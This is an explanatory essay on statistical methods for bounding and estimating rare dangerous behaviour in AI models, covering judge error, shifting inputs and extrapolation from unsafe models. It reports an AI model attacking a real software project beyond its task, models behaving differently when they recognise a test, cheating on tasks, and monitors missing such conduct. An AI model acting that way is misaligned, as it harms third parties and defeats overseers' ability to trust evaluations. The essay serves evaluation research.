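A reactor's protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. Engineers normally reset it after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state. Each simulated incident should shut the reactor down, so it is easy to tell whether the system responded correctly. AI models meet the conditions less well. Unlike reactor software, they may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

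### Many trials of few prompts

Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 always triggers the dangerous behaviour and the rest never do. An evaluator who tries 3,000 different, randomly chosen prompts once each has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%, chance of never seeing the behaviour. An evaluator who tries 100 such prompts 30 times each also runs 3,000 trials, but has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, chance of never seeing it, because repeating a prompt always gives the same result.

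| Design | Chance of no event | Bound if all trials were independent | Bound the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, once each | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 prompts, 30 times each | 90% | 0.1% | 3% |
| One prompt, 3,000 times | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95% |

The last column counts prompts instead of trials. This is always safe if the evaluator chose the prompts at random, because the worst case for a given average rate is that every prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour, so repeats add no information. If prompts trigger it only some of the time, repeats add some information, but never as much as the same number of new prompts.

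The formulas for both stopping rules hold despite variation between prompts if the evaluator draws a new prompt at random for every trial. Each trial then has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of an event, whatever happened in earlier trials.

Repeats damage the fixed-success rule in a different way. Suppose the evaluator runs each prompt 30 times before moving to the next, and stops at the tenth event. All ten events will come from the first bad prompt, so they carry about as much information as one. The usual upper bound for ten events in N trials, about 15.7/N, is below the true rate whenever the first 524 prompts are harmless. This happens 59% of the time, but the bound should be too low at most 5% of the time.

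The worst case is when an evaluator picks one prompt and retries it until an event occurs or the test reaches its cap. The prompt has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, in which case the test runs to the cap. If the cap is a million trials, the calculated upper bound is 3 in a million, more than 300 times below the true rate. Raising the cap lowers the bound further without making it more accurate. If the prompt is a bad one, the test ends on trial 1 with an estimated rate of 100%. Either result is correct for the chosen prompt but can't be applied to the others.

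### Hidden failures

Real prompts are seldom this extreme, and two lines of work from 2026 indicate how much they vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 100 responses to each prompt at several *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. About 5.5% of responses counted as failures at a temperature of 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

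The main experiment tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection organised by type of risk. Broadwater compared three responses per prompt, which is close to normal benchmark practice, with 100 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

Broadwater treats each response as an independent trial. A longer account of the method, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), calls this a practical approximation and warns that temporary problems with the service, among other things, could make responses resemble one another. The stated uncertainty would then be too small. (It also counts gibberish as a failure, so the rates are not purely rates of dangerous behaviour.)

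At a temperature of 0 the model picks the most probable word each time, so repeats of a prompt should be nearly identical. A failure rate of 5.5% could then come mostly from about one prompt in 18 that fails every time. Repeats probably add the least information at this temperature, which is also the setting with the most repeats.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts. They ran every prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate test.

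| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall failure rate hardly changed, although the second test was 30 times as large. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen handled safely five times out of five, 790 produced at least one failure in the longer test. Broadwater had argued that shallow testing substantially underestimates risk. These figures suggest that shallow testing underestimates how many prompts can fail but gives a roughly accurate overall failure rate.

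The results also rule out a single constant rate. If every prompt had Gemma's average rate of 0.63%, about 3,500 of them would have failed at least once in 150 runs, but only 290 did. Kaur's correction for prompts from one template works for repeated prompts too. It divides the number of trials by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. In the always-or-never example ρ is 1 and the factor is m. For Gemma, the counts in the table imply that ρ is at least 0.11 and the factor at least 17. The longer test's 854,100 responses therefore say no more about the average rate over all such prompts than about 50,000 independent ones would.

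Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the five-run results to predict which apparently safe prompts would fail later. Among the 10% it ranked riskiest for Qwen, 40.8% failed in the longer test, compared with 16.0% of all the apparently safe prompts. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well, which supports Kaur's assumption that a model responds similarly to similar prompts. The rankings help evaluators find failures, but an evaluator who concentrates on the risky prompts can no longer estimate the overall rate directly from the results.

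### When the judge is wrong

Someone or something has to decide whether each trial was an event, and for large tests this is usually another AI model, called the judge. Its *recall* is the share of real events that it catches. If recall is s and there are no false alarms, the judge flags trials at a rate of s × p, and the rule of three gives a bound on that rate, not on p. The bound on p is

3 / (s × n)

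If the judge catches only half of the dangerous events, the upper bound on their rate doubles. After 3,000 trials without a flag, the evaluator can claim a rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000. A model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce no flags in those trials 22% of the time. Estimates from a fixed-success test must also be doubled, because reaching ten flags takes twice as many trials on average when the judge misses half the events.

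To check their judge, Broadwater and Broadwater had one author score 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The author and the judge agreed on 80.0% of them. The judge's recall was 76.0%, and 81.1% of the responses it flagged were real failures. These percentages correspond to the judge catching 73 of 96 real failures and wrongly flagging 17 of 104 acceptable responses.

With a recall of 76%, the bound after n trials without a flag would be about 3.9/n. But the 76% comes from a small sample (73 out of 96). If the evaluator allows a 2.5% chance of error for the recall and another 2.5% for the event rate, recall could be as low as 66%, and the bound rises to about 5.6/n. A judge that looks fairly good can therefore give a bound nearly as loose as one known to miss half of all events.

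The 200 responses can't have been typical, either. The judge wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable ones, yet in the main experiment it flagged only 7.5% of all Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's. Nearly half of the 200 were real failures, so the sample was probably chosen to contain many difficult or harmful responses. Such a sample is sensible for measuring recall when failures are rare, but it is little help in estimating how often the judge would raise false alarms in an ordinary test.

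False alarms matter most under the fixed-success rule. Suppose the true event rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches every event but also flags 1 harmless trial in 500. A test that stops at the first flag lasts about 476 trials on average, and the flag is false 20 times out of 21. Even if the evaluator waits for ten flags, the chance that all ten are false is 61%.

Under the fixed-sample rule, false alarms raise the count without shortening the test. The upper bound is then higher than it needs to be, which is safer than one that is too low. But in a pass/fail test that allows no flags, false alarms would cause a model that never misbehaves to fail 99.8% of the time over 3,000 trials.

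An evaluator can handle false alarms by reading each flagged transcript and continuing the test if nothing dangerous happened. Missed events are harder to catch because there can be hundreds of thousands of unflagged transcripts, too many to read. Reading a random sample helps only if misses are common. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and the judge misses half the events, only about 1 in 2,000 unflagged transcripts contains a missed event.

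The formula also assumes that recall is the same for every kind of event. A judge might catch 76% of events overall but none of a particular kind, and more trials won't reveal that kind. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a possible example in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's cybertesting. They write that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident during Anthropic's own tests, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

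### When the inputs change

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how the bound changes if real use has a different mix of inputs from the test. They divide inputs into classes, which for a reactor are kinds of incident. Class i has an unknown event rate qᵢ, gets nᵢ of the n trials, and makes up a share wᵢ of real use.

If no trial produces an event, the rates that the test has not ruled out at 95% confidence are, to a close approximation, those with

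q₁n₁ + q₂n₂ + … ≤ 3

The event rate in use is w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, and the bound is the largest value this can take. It is largest when all of the remaining risk is in the class with the fewest trials relative to its share of use. The bound is therefore at most

3 × (the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ)

When the test matches real use, every wᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/n and the bound is the rule of three. Otherwise, the rule-of-three bound is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's share of use to its share of the test.

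In one example, 3,000 trials are divided among five classes, and one class gets only six trials, or 0.2% of the total. If the test matches real use, the upper bound on the event rate is about 0.1%. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use, its share is 51 times as large as in the test, and the formula gives a bound of 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%, still 40 times the original, because six trials without an event are only weak evidence that events are rare in a class that makes up about a tenth of use.

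Extra trials in the right classes undo most of the increase in the bound. Adding 300 to the neglected class lowers the bound to 0.22%. Adding 300 to every class returns it to 0.1% for any mix in which no class's share rises by more than ten percentage points. A few trials may be enough for very rare classes. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest at least five for each, so meeting that minimum for 50 rare classes would take at most 250 trials beyond the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000.

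This works for a reactor because engineers can list the kinds of incident it has to handle, but developers of a general-purpose AI model can't list everything people will ask of it. If 1% of use is of an untested kind, the model might misbehave every time in that 1%, so the bound can't go below 1% however many other trials are run. A test that stops at its first event can have the same gap if the evaluator tests one kind of use at a time, because it may end before reaching the later kinds.

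Test writers usually include far more provocative prompts than ordinary users would send. The rate of dangerous behaviour may therefore be higher in the test than in use. This errs on the side of caution, but only for dangers that provocative prompts bring out. The cybertesting incident arose during a long technical task, and the model's answers to direct questions would have been misleading about its behaviour there.

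### Answers and actions

Järviniemi and colleagues showed this by replaying the incident. They took Mythos 5's summary of its work from just before it submitted malicious code to the project, and added facts showing that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then had the model continue from the edited summary while another program simulated the internet, and repeated this 25 times at each of nine levels of editing.

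After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people and was outside the task's scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with 16 added facts. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test made up of questions about right and wrong in the same situation where it attacked.

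These runs all start from one incident, so they repeat a single prompt. To find out how general the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran each two to five times per model. An event was an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Event rate | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
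| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

If Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an event were independent, the upper bound on its event rate would be 1%. But the runs covered only 100 different exercises, and if repeated runs of an exercise always had the same outcome, the bound would be 3%. For GPT-5.5, with 500 runs, the same two calculations give 0.6% and 3%. Judging by its own reasoning, GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack seemed impractical, so its rate might not be zero in an easier environment.

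### Models that recognise a test

The newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

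Suspicion of being tested has since become more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

If suspicion affects Mythos 5.2's behaviour, this figure means the test might reveal little about real use. The figure does not show that suspicion has this effect, since a model can raise the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or believe it and carry on as before. We can apply Bishop and Povyakalo's formula to two classes of input, those where the model suspects a test and those where it does not. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the second class makes up nearly all of use but only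 4% of the trials, so the bound grows by a factor of about 25. After 3,000 trials without an event, it would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. In every one, a simple measurement of internal activity distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages much better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign that it knew about the test, and the internal measurement hardly predicted which responses did. (Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in topic and style, so the measurement may partly reflect those differences.)

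Recognising a test can also raise the measured rate of dangerous behaviour. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that thinks nobody can be hurt may attack more readily. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 prompts. The model was more likely to comply with a harmful request when it thought the request was a test of its capabilities.

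Throwing out such runs would be a mistake, though, because a model that misbehaves when it thinks nothing is real can also misbehave in real use. In the original incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that its models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal use.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

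The most direct way to find out whether test trials misrepresent the deployed model is to change only the model's belief that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to the start of a task that tempted models to cheat. The sentence said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

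This is a large effect from one sentence, though peralice calls the work very tentative and it covers a single artificial task. If the model already suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence, the true effect of recognising a test could be larger. But few tests are so plainly identified as tests, and cheating on a programming task is very different from attacking someone's software.

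*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Correcting the event rate requires both estimates.

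Earlier experiments disagree on how much awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues cite one in which a model's stated awareness had little effect, and others in which it made models refuse more requests or take fewer covert actions. They also mention models that scored as safer after training on documents describing how evaluations work, even though the models' outputs never mentioned recognising a test.

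Some researchers try to adjust a model's recognition of tests directly by *steering*, which means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it responds. If steering a model away from recognising a test makes it misbehave more, recognition may have been holding it back, or steering may only have weakened its tendency to refuse requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the added pattern may overlap with the patterns that make a model refuse.

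### What could narrow the gap

More trials can't show whether tests misrepresent the deployed model, whichever stopping rule is used. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real runs but never in tests, because it recognises every one. A fixed sample of a million trials will contain no events, and a fixed-success test capped at a million trials will run to its cap. Both will give an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is correct for tests but far below the 1% rate in real runs.

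Experiments like peralice's can help if the evaluator also does the reverse, removing signs of a test one by one and measuring the event rate each time. If the rate stays flat as the test becomes harder to recognise, that is some reason to expect a similar rate in use. If it keeps rising, the last figure is probably still too low. Rare behaviours require many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1 and 5 in 1,000, an evaluator needs roughly 3,000 independent trials under each condition.

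More realistic tests would make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often, and they are working on better simulations. Trials that start from records of real work also match the inputs the deployed model receives, though a model may still notice that its tool results are invented.

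Records of real use almost entirely avoid the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested, because the runs are not tests. If an evaluator draws 3,000 independent runs at random from a month of use and finds no event, the rule of three applies to that month. The judge may still have missed events, and the result may not hold if the model or its users later change. The main drawback is that this evidence is available only after release, when an event can harm someone.

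## Can rates too small to observe be estimated another way?

If a behaviour occurs once in a million trials, a fixed-success test that stops after ten events takes ten million trials on average. Several methods avoid most of these trials by collecting events in a setting where they are common, then estimating how rare they are in the setting that matters. The first setting may use the most failure-prone prompts, an unsafe version of the model, or a series of models between the safe version and the unsafe one. Reliability engineers similarly run a component at high temperature so that it fails within weeks, then estimate its life at normal temperatures.

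This provides events to count, but the estimate then depends on an assumption linking the two settings. If that assumption is wrong, collecting more events makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

### From the worst prompts to a larger deployment

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a dangerous response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the event rate of a single prompt its *elicitation probability*. If a company tests 1,000 prompts and its users will send 100,000, the users' worst prompt will probably be worse than any in the test. The method forecasts how much worse:

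1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1 in 100,000.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and in a straight-line extrapolation it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is about 1 in 32,000 for the worst prompt in 10,000, and about 1 in 2,400 for the worst in 100,000.

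The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions, after suitable scaling. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* family, partly by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink during training. The upper tail of a Gumbel distribution is almost straight on this plot, but the theory does not guarantee a straight line over a hundredfold extrapolation. For example, if the scores were normally distributed, their maximum would also approach a Gumbel distribution, but the plot would keep bending and the forecast would be too high.

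To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that the model would respond with a specific sentence containing key information. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence without any sampling.

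The Gumbel method was used to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from a separate set of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores was worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

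Considering only one sentence misses every other way of giving the same information, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the highest probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which leaves less room for error.

No forecast reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the later prompts. That would not hold if attackers adapted their prompts to the model. In another experiment, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew the further they reached, as it would if the curve bent.

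### Reweighting events from an unsafe model

*Importance sampling* starts with a single prompt. The evaluator samples responses from a *proposal*, a model that misbehaves often, and gives each event a weight to correct for this:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum, over all events, of P(response)/Q(response)

Here N is the number of responses, P is a response's probability under the model of interest, and Q is its probability under the proposal.

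For example, suppose there are only two dangerous responses. The model gives response A with probability 6 in 100,000 and response B with probability 4 in 100,000, so its event rate is 1 in 10,000. The proposal gives A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time. The weights are 0.00006/0.3 = 0.0002 for A and 0.00004/0.1 = 0.0004 for B. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 300 As and 100 Bs, and the estimate is

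(300 × 0.0002 + 100 × 0.0004) / 1,000 = 0.0001

The relative standard error is about 4%, which direct sampling would need about 5.6 million trials to match. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every dangerous response that the model can.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, built proposal distributions by steering five small open models towards harmful answers. To keep the importance weights stable, they could mix the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Of the 313 harmful requests they tested, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% when it gave only its most probable answer, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts each.

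The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with these direct counts and used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for a rate near 1 in 10,000. But each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request. For one request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but it was 14% for a reworded version.

### When one event carries the estimate

If the proposal in the example instead gave B only once in 20,000 responses, and nothing else changed, B's weight would rise to 0.8. About 95% of batches of 1,000 samples would contain no B, and their estimate would be about 6 in 100,000, which is 40% too low. A batch with one B would give an estimate of 86 in 100,000, nearly nine times the true rate. These errors would still cancel out on average over many batches, but a tester with only one batch can't rely on that.

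A batch without B also looks reliable. It has about 300 events with identical weights, so the apparent relative standard error is 5%, when the true figure is 179%. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) split the squared relative standard error into two parts:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's responses that are events, and D measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of events. In the first example D is 0.12, and in the second it is about 960. An evaluator who has never seen B would calculate a D of zero.

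This happened in tests of code-writing models. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared estimates from 1,024 scored trials with much larger direct counts. In one task, a rare failure appeared once in the importance-sampling batch and made the estimate 11 times too high. In a separate experiment, one response supplied 99.1% of an estimate. When the researchers made the proposal slightly less safe, that response did not appear in the new batch, and the estimate was 283 times too low. They made the same change for all 35 targets, and the median error was only a factor of 1.33, so the typical result did not reveal the problem.

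Scoring mistakes also distort the estimate. In the example, a harmless response has a weight of about 1.7. If the judge wrongly flags one of the roughly 600 harmless responses, the estimate rises by 17 times the true rate.

Other researchers have tried to find better proposals or avoid using one. Yang and colleagues train the proposal to produce the event while penalising it for drifting from the original model, though they note that the observed weights cannot prove that the proposal covers every kind of event. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and, partway through generation, shift the sampling budget towards unfinished responses that look more likely to end in an event.

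### Extrapolating from models in between

A third method measures how the event rate changes between an unsafe model and a safe one. In a forum post from May 2026, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used the small model Qwen 3 4B and a version without its tendency to refuse requests. Before a model picks a token, it gives each candidate a number called a *logit*, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. They blended the two models' logits at every step:

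blended logit = α × safe model's logit + (1 − α) × unsafe model's logit

This is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the safe one at α = 1. They found that the logarithm of the event rate was roughly a straight line in α when the rate was below about 50%. So they measured the rate at several values of α where events were common and extended the line to α = 1.

When samples are small, chance differences in the counts can change the line's slope a lot. Suppose 100 trials at α = 0.6 give 20 events, and 100 trials at α = 0.7 give two. The rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1, so the forecast at α = 1 is 1 in 50,000. With one event at α = 0.7 instead of two, the forecast would be 1 in 800,000, and with three it would be about 1 in 9,900. Pernice and Aranguri used steps of 0.05, which gives more points and makes the line less sensitive to any one count.

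Their stopping rule probably also pushes the estimates up. They moved towards the safe model until a batch contained no events, and left that batch out of the fit. At a true rate of 0.5%, a batch of 100 trials has only a 39% chance of containing an event, and if it does, the recorded rate is at least 1%. A fixed-success rule at values of α chosen in advance would avoid this bias. It also allows an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of the rate, which is the quantity the line is fitted to.

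The "30×" in the title refers to ranking prompts, not estimating their rates. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that produced no harmful answers in 100 trials and asked which would produce at least one in 100,000 trials. Their method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many trials. It also outperformed importance sampling, though they used the fully unsafe model as the proposal instead of searching for a better one. The ranking would have been the same if every estimate had been ten times too high, so the result is little evidence that the estimated rates are accurate.

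Reichherzer and colleagues did check the rates. They trained Qwen3-8B to write secure code, then moved its token probabilities in the opposite direction, past their original values, until insecure code was common. Their method, ALE, needs only one batch of scored trials from this less safe model. The event rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm along this direction equals the average slope of the log probabilities of the failures in the batch. Those slopes can be calculated from the models' token probabilities.

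Thirty-seven of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. On short pieces of code, where each failure took a single form, importance sampling with a carefully chosen proposal was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many scored trials. Longer functions could fail in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 targets, with each estimate divided by the direct count. *Coverage* is the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the less safe model's failures.

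| Direct count | Coverage | Importance sampling | ALE extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in 175,104 | 0% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 5 in 50,000 | 0% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 20 in 5,120 | 90% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 29 in 150,016 | 97% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

In the first row, the importance sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and even the top of its 95% interval was 50 times too low. Importance sampling was more accurate when coverage was high, but an evaluator can't calculate coverage without the direct count.

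The second and third rows cover two stages of training on the same task. At both stages, every directly counted failure used a safe method to load a file but mishandled an error, whereas the training had targeted an unsafe loading method. The extrapolation was close in one case and too low by a factor of eight in the other, so the close result may be partly luck.

Reichherzer and colleagues make no estimate if more than half of the batch fails, because the line bends as the rate approaches 100%. Without this rule, two further estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. They added the rule after collecting the direct counts for that task, so the rule still needs to be tested on new counts.

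### Scoring an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors, and common scores handle an estimate of exactly zero badly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score called the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. For a true rate q and an estimate x, it is

q^(a−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, with t running from q to x

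The exponent a sets how much an underestimate counts relative to an overestimate by the same factor. At 1.5 they count about equally, and above that underestimates count more. The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero.

With a = 2, this is the same as adding ε to both the estimate and the true rate, then using an older score, the Itakura–Saito loss, q/x − ln(q/x) − 1. The table shows the penalties when the true rate is 1 in a million and ε is 1 in a billion.

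| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito | SPB, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 8.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Zero | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | infinite | infinite | 993 |

Squared error penalises an estimate of zero much less than a tenfold overestimate, but a safety test should do the reverse. The next two scores give any estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so a single zero makes a method's other estimates irrelevant to its score. Earlier researchers avoided this by adjusting the estimates before scoring them, but they needed the true rates to do so. The SPB loss needs no such adjustment, although its penalty for zero depends heavily on the choice of ε.

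Parulekar and Liu tested several ways to estimate the probability that a random input makes a chosen token the most probable next one, using very small models with one to four layers. Methods that searched for inputs with this effect often returned an estimate of zero. The ranking of the other methods depended on how the score weighted over- and underestimates. Parulekar and Liu's own method did best, or tied, when the two counted about equally, while an older method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates counted more. An evaluator should therefore decide how bad each kind of error is before comparing methods.

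Yang and colleagues use a simpler score. They repeat each estimate many times, measure the errors in orders of magnitude, and report the size of error that 95% of the estimates stay within. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method fails if it returns zero more than 5% of the time.

The way a study handles zero counts can make an estimation method look more accurate than it is. Angell and colleagues left out requests with a direct count of zero and raised any estimate below 1 in a million to that figure. Suppose the true rate for a request is 1 in 100,000. The request enters the comparison only if at least one event occurs in 10,000 direct trials, which happens about 10% of the time. The directly measured rate is then at least ten times too high, so a perfect estimate would look too low by the same factor.

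### Why most checks stop near 1 in 100,000

These methods are most useful when direct counting is impossible, which is also when they are hardest to check. Yang and colleagues calculate that directly measuring a rate of 1 in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion trials. The table shows how far each group could check single event rates.

| Source | Lowest rates checked | Basis of the check |
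|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 trials per request |
| Pernice and Aranguri | about 1 in 100,000 (ranking only) | 100,000 trials per prompt |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | a few in 100,000 | up to about 200,000 trials per target in the longer tasks |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | sums of token probabilities |

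Even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four events at a rate of 1 in a billion, so the reference figure has a relative standard error of about 48%. Yang and colleagues avoided counting by choosing events such as "this token appears somewhere in the response". At each step, the model gives the probability that the token comes next. Adding these probabilities until the token first appears or the response ends, then averaging the sums over many responses, estimates the event rate even if the token appears in none of them.

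For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method needed on average over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, including training the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate. But the proposal could be trained directly on the token's probability, and few dangerous behaviours have such a convenient signal. When the event was that three particular words all appeared, in any order, the method needed at most 11 times less computing than direct sampling. For the most common such event, it needed about 150 times more.

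Good results at 1 in 100,000 do not guarantee good results at 1 in 100 million. In ALE, the possible error from bending, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with the square of the distance extrapolated, so doubling the distance can quadruple the error. Importance sampling does not need a straight line, but it can miss a kind of event that becomes important only after training has removed the more common kinds.

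### What an estimate adds to a zero-event result

As shown earlier, 3,000 trials without an event can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. An estimate from an unsafe model could suggest which is closer, show whether new training made a rare behaviour rarer, or reveal kinds of failure that the 3,000 trials missed. It could also help justify the prior for a conservative Bayesian calculation. The estimate does not lower the 95% bound of 3/n, because that bound does not depend on any link between the safe model and the unsafe one. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

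The direct trials can also test the estimate, but a test with no events can expose a large overestimate while missing a large underestimate. If 10,000 independent trials produce no event, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 is almost certainly too high, since the chance of that result would be about 1 in 22,000. An estimate of 1 in a million fits the result well, but there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no event if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate.
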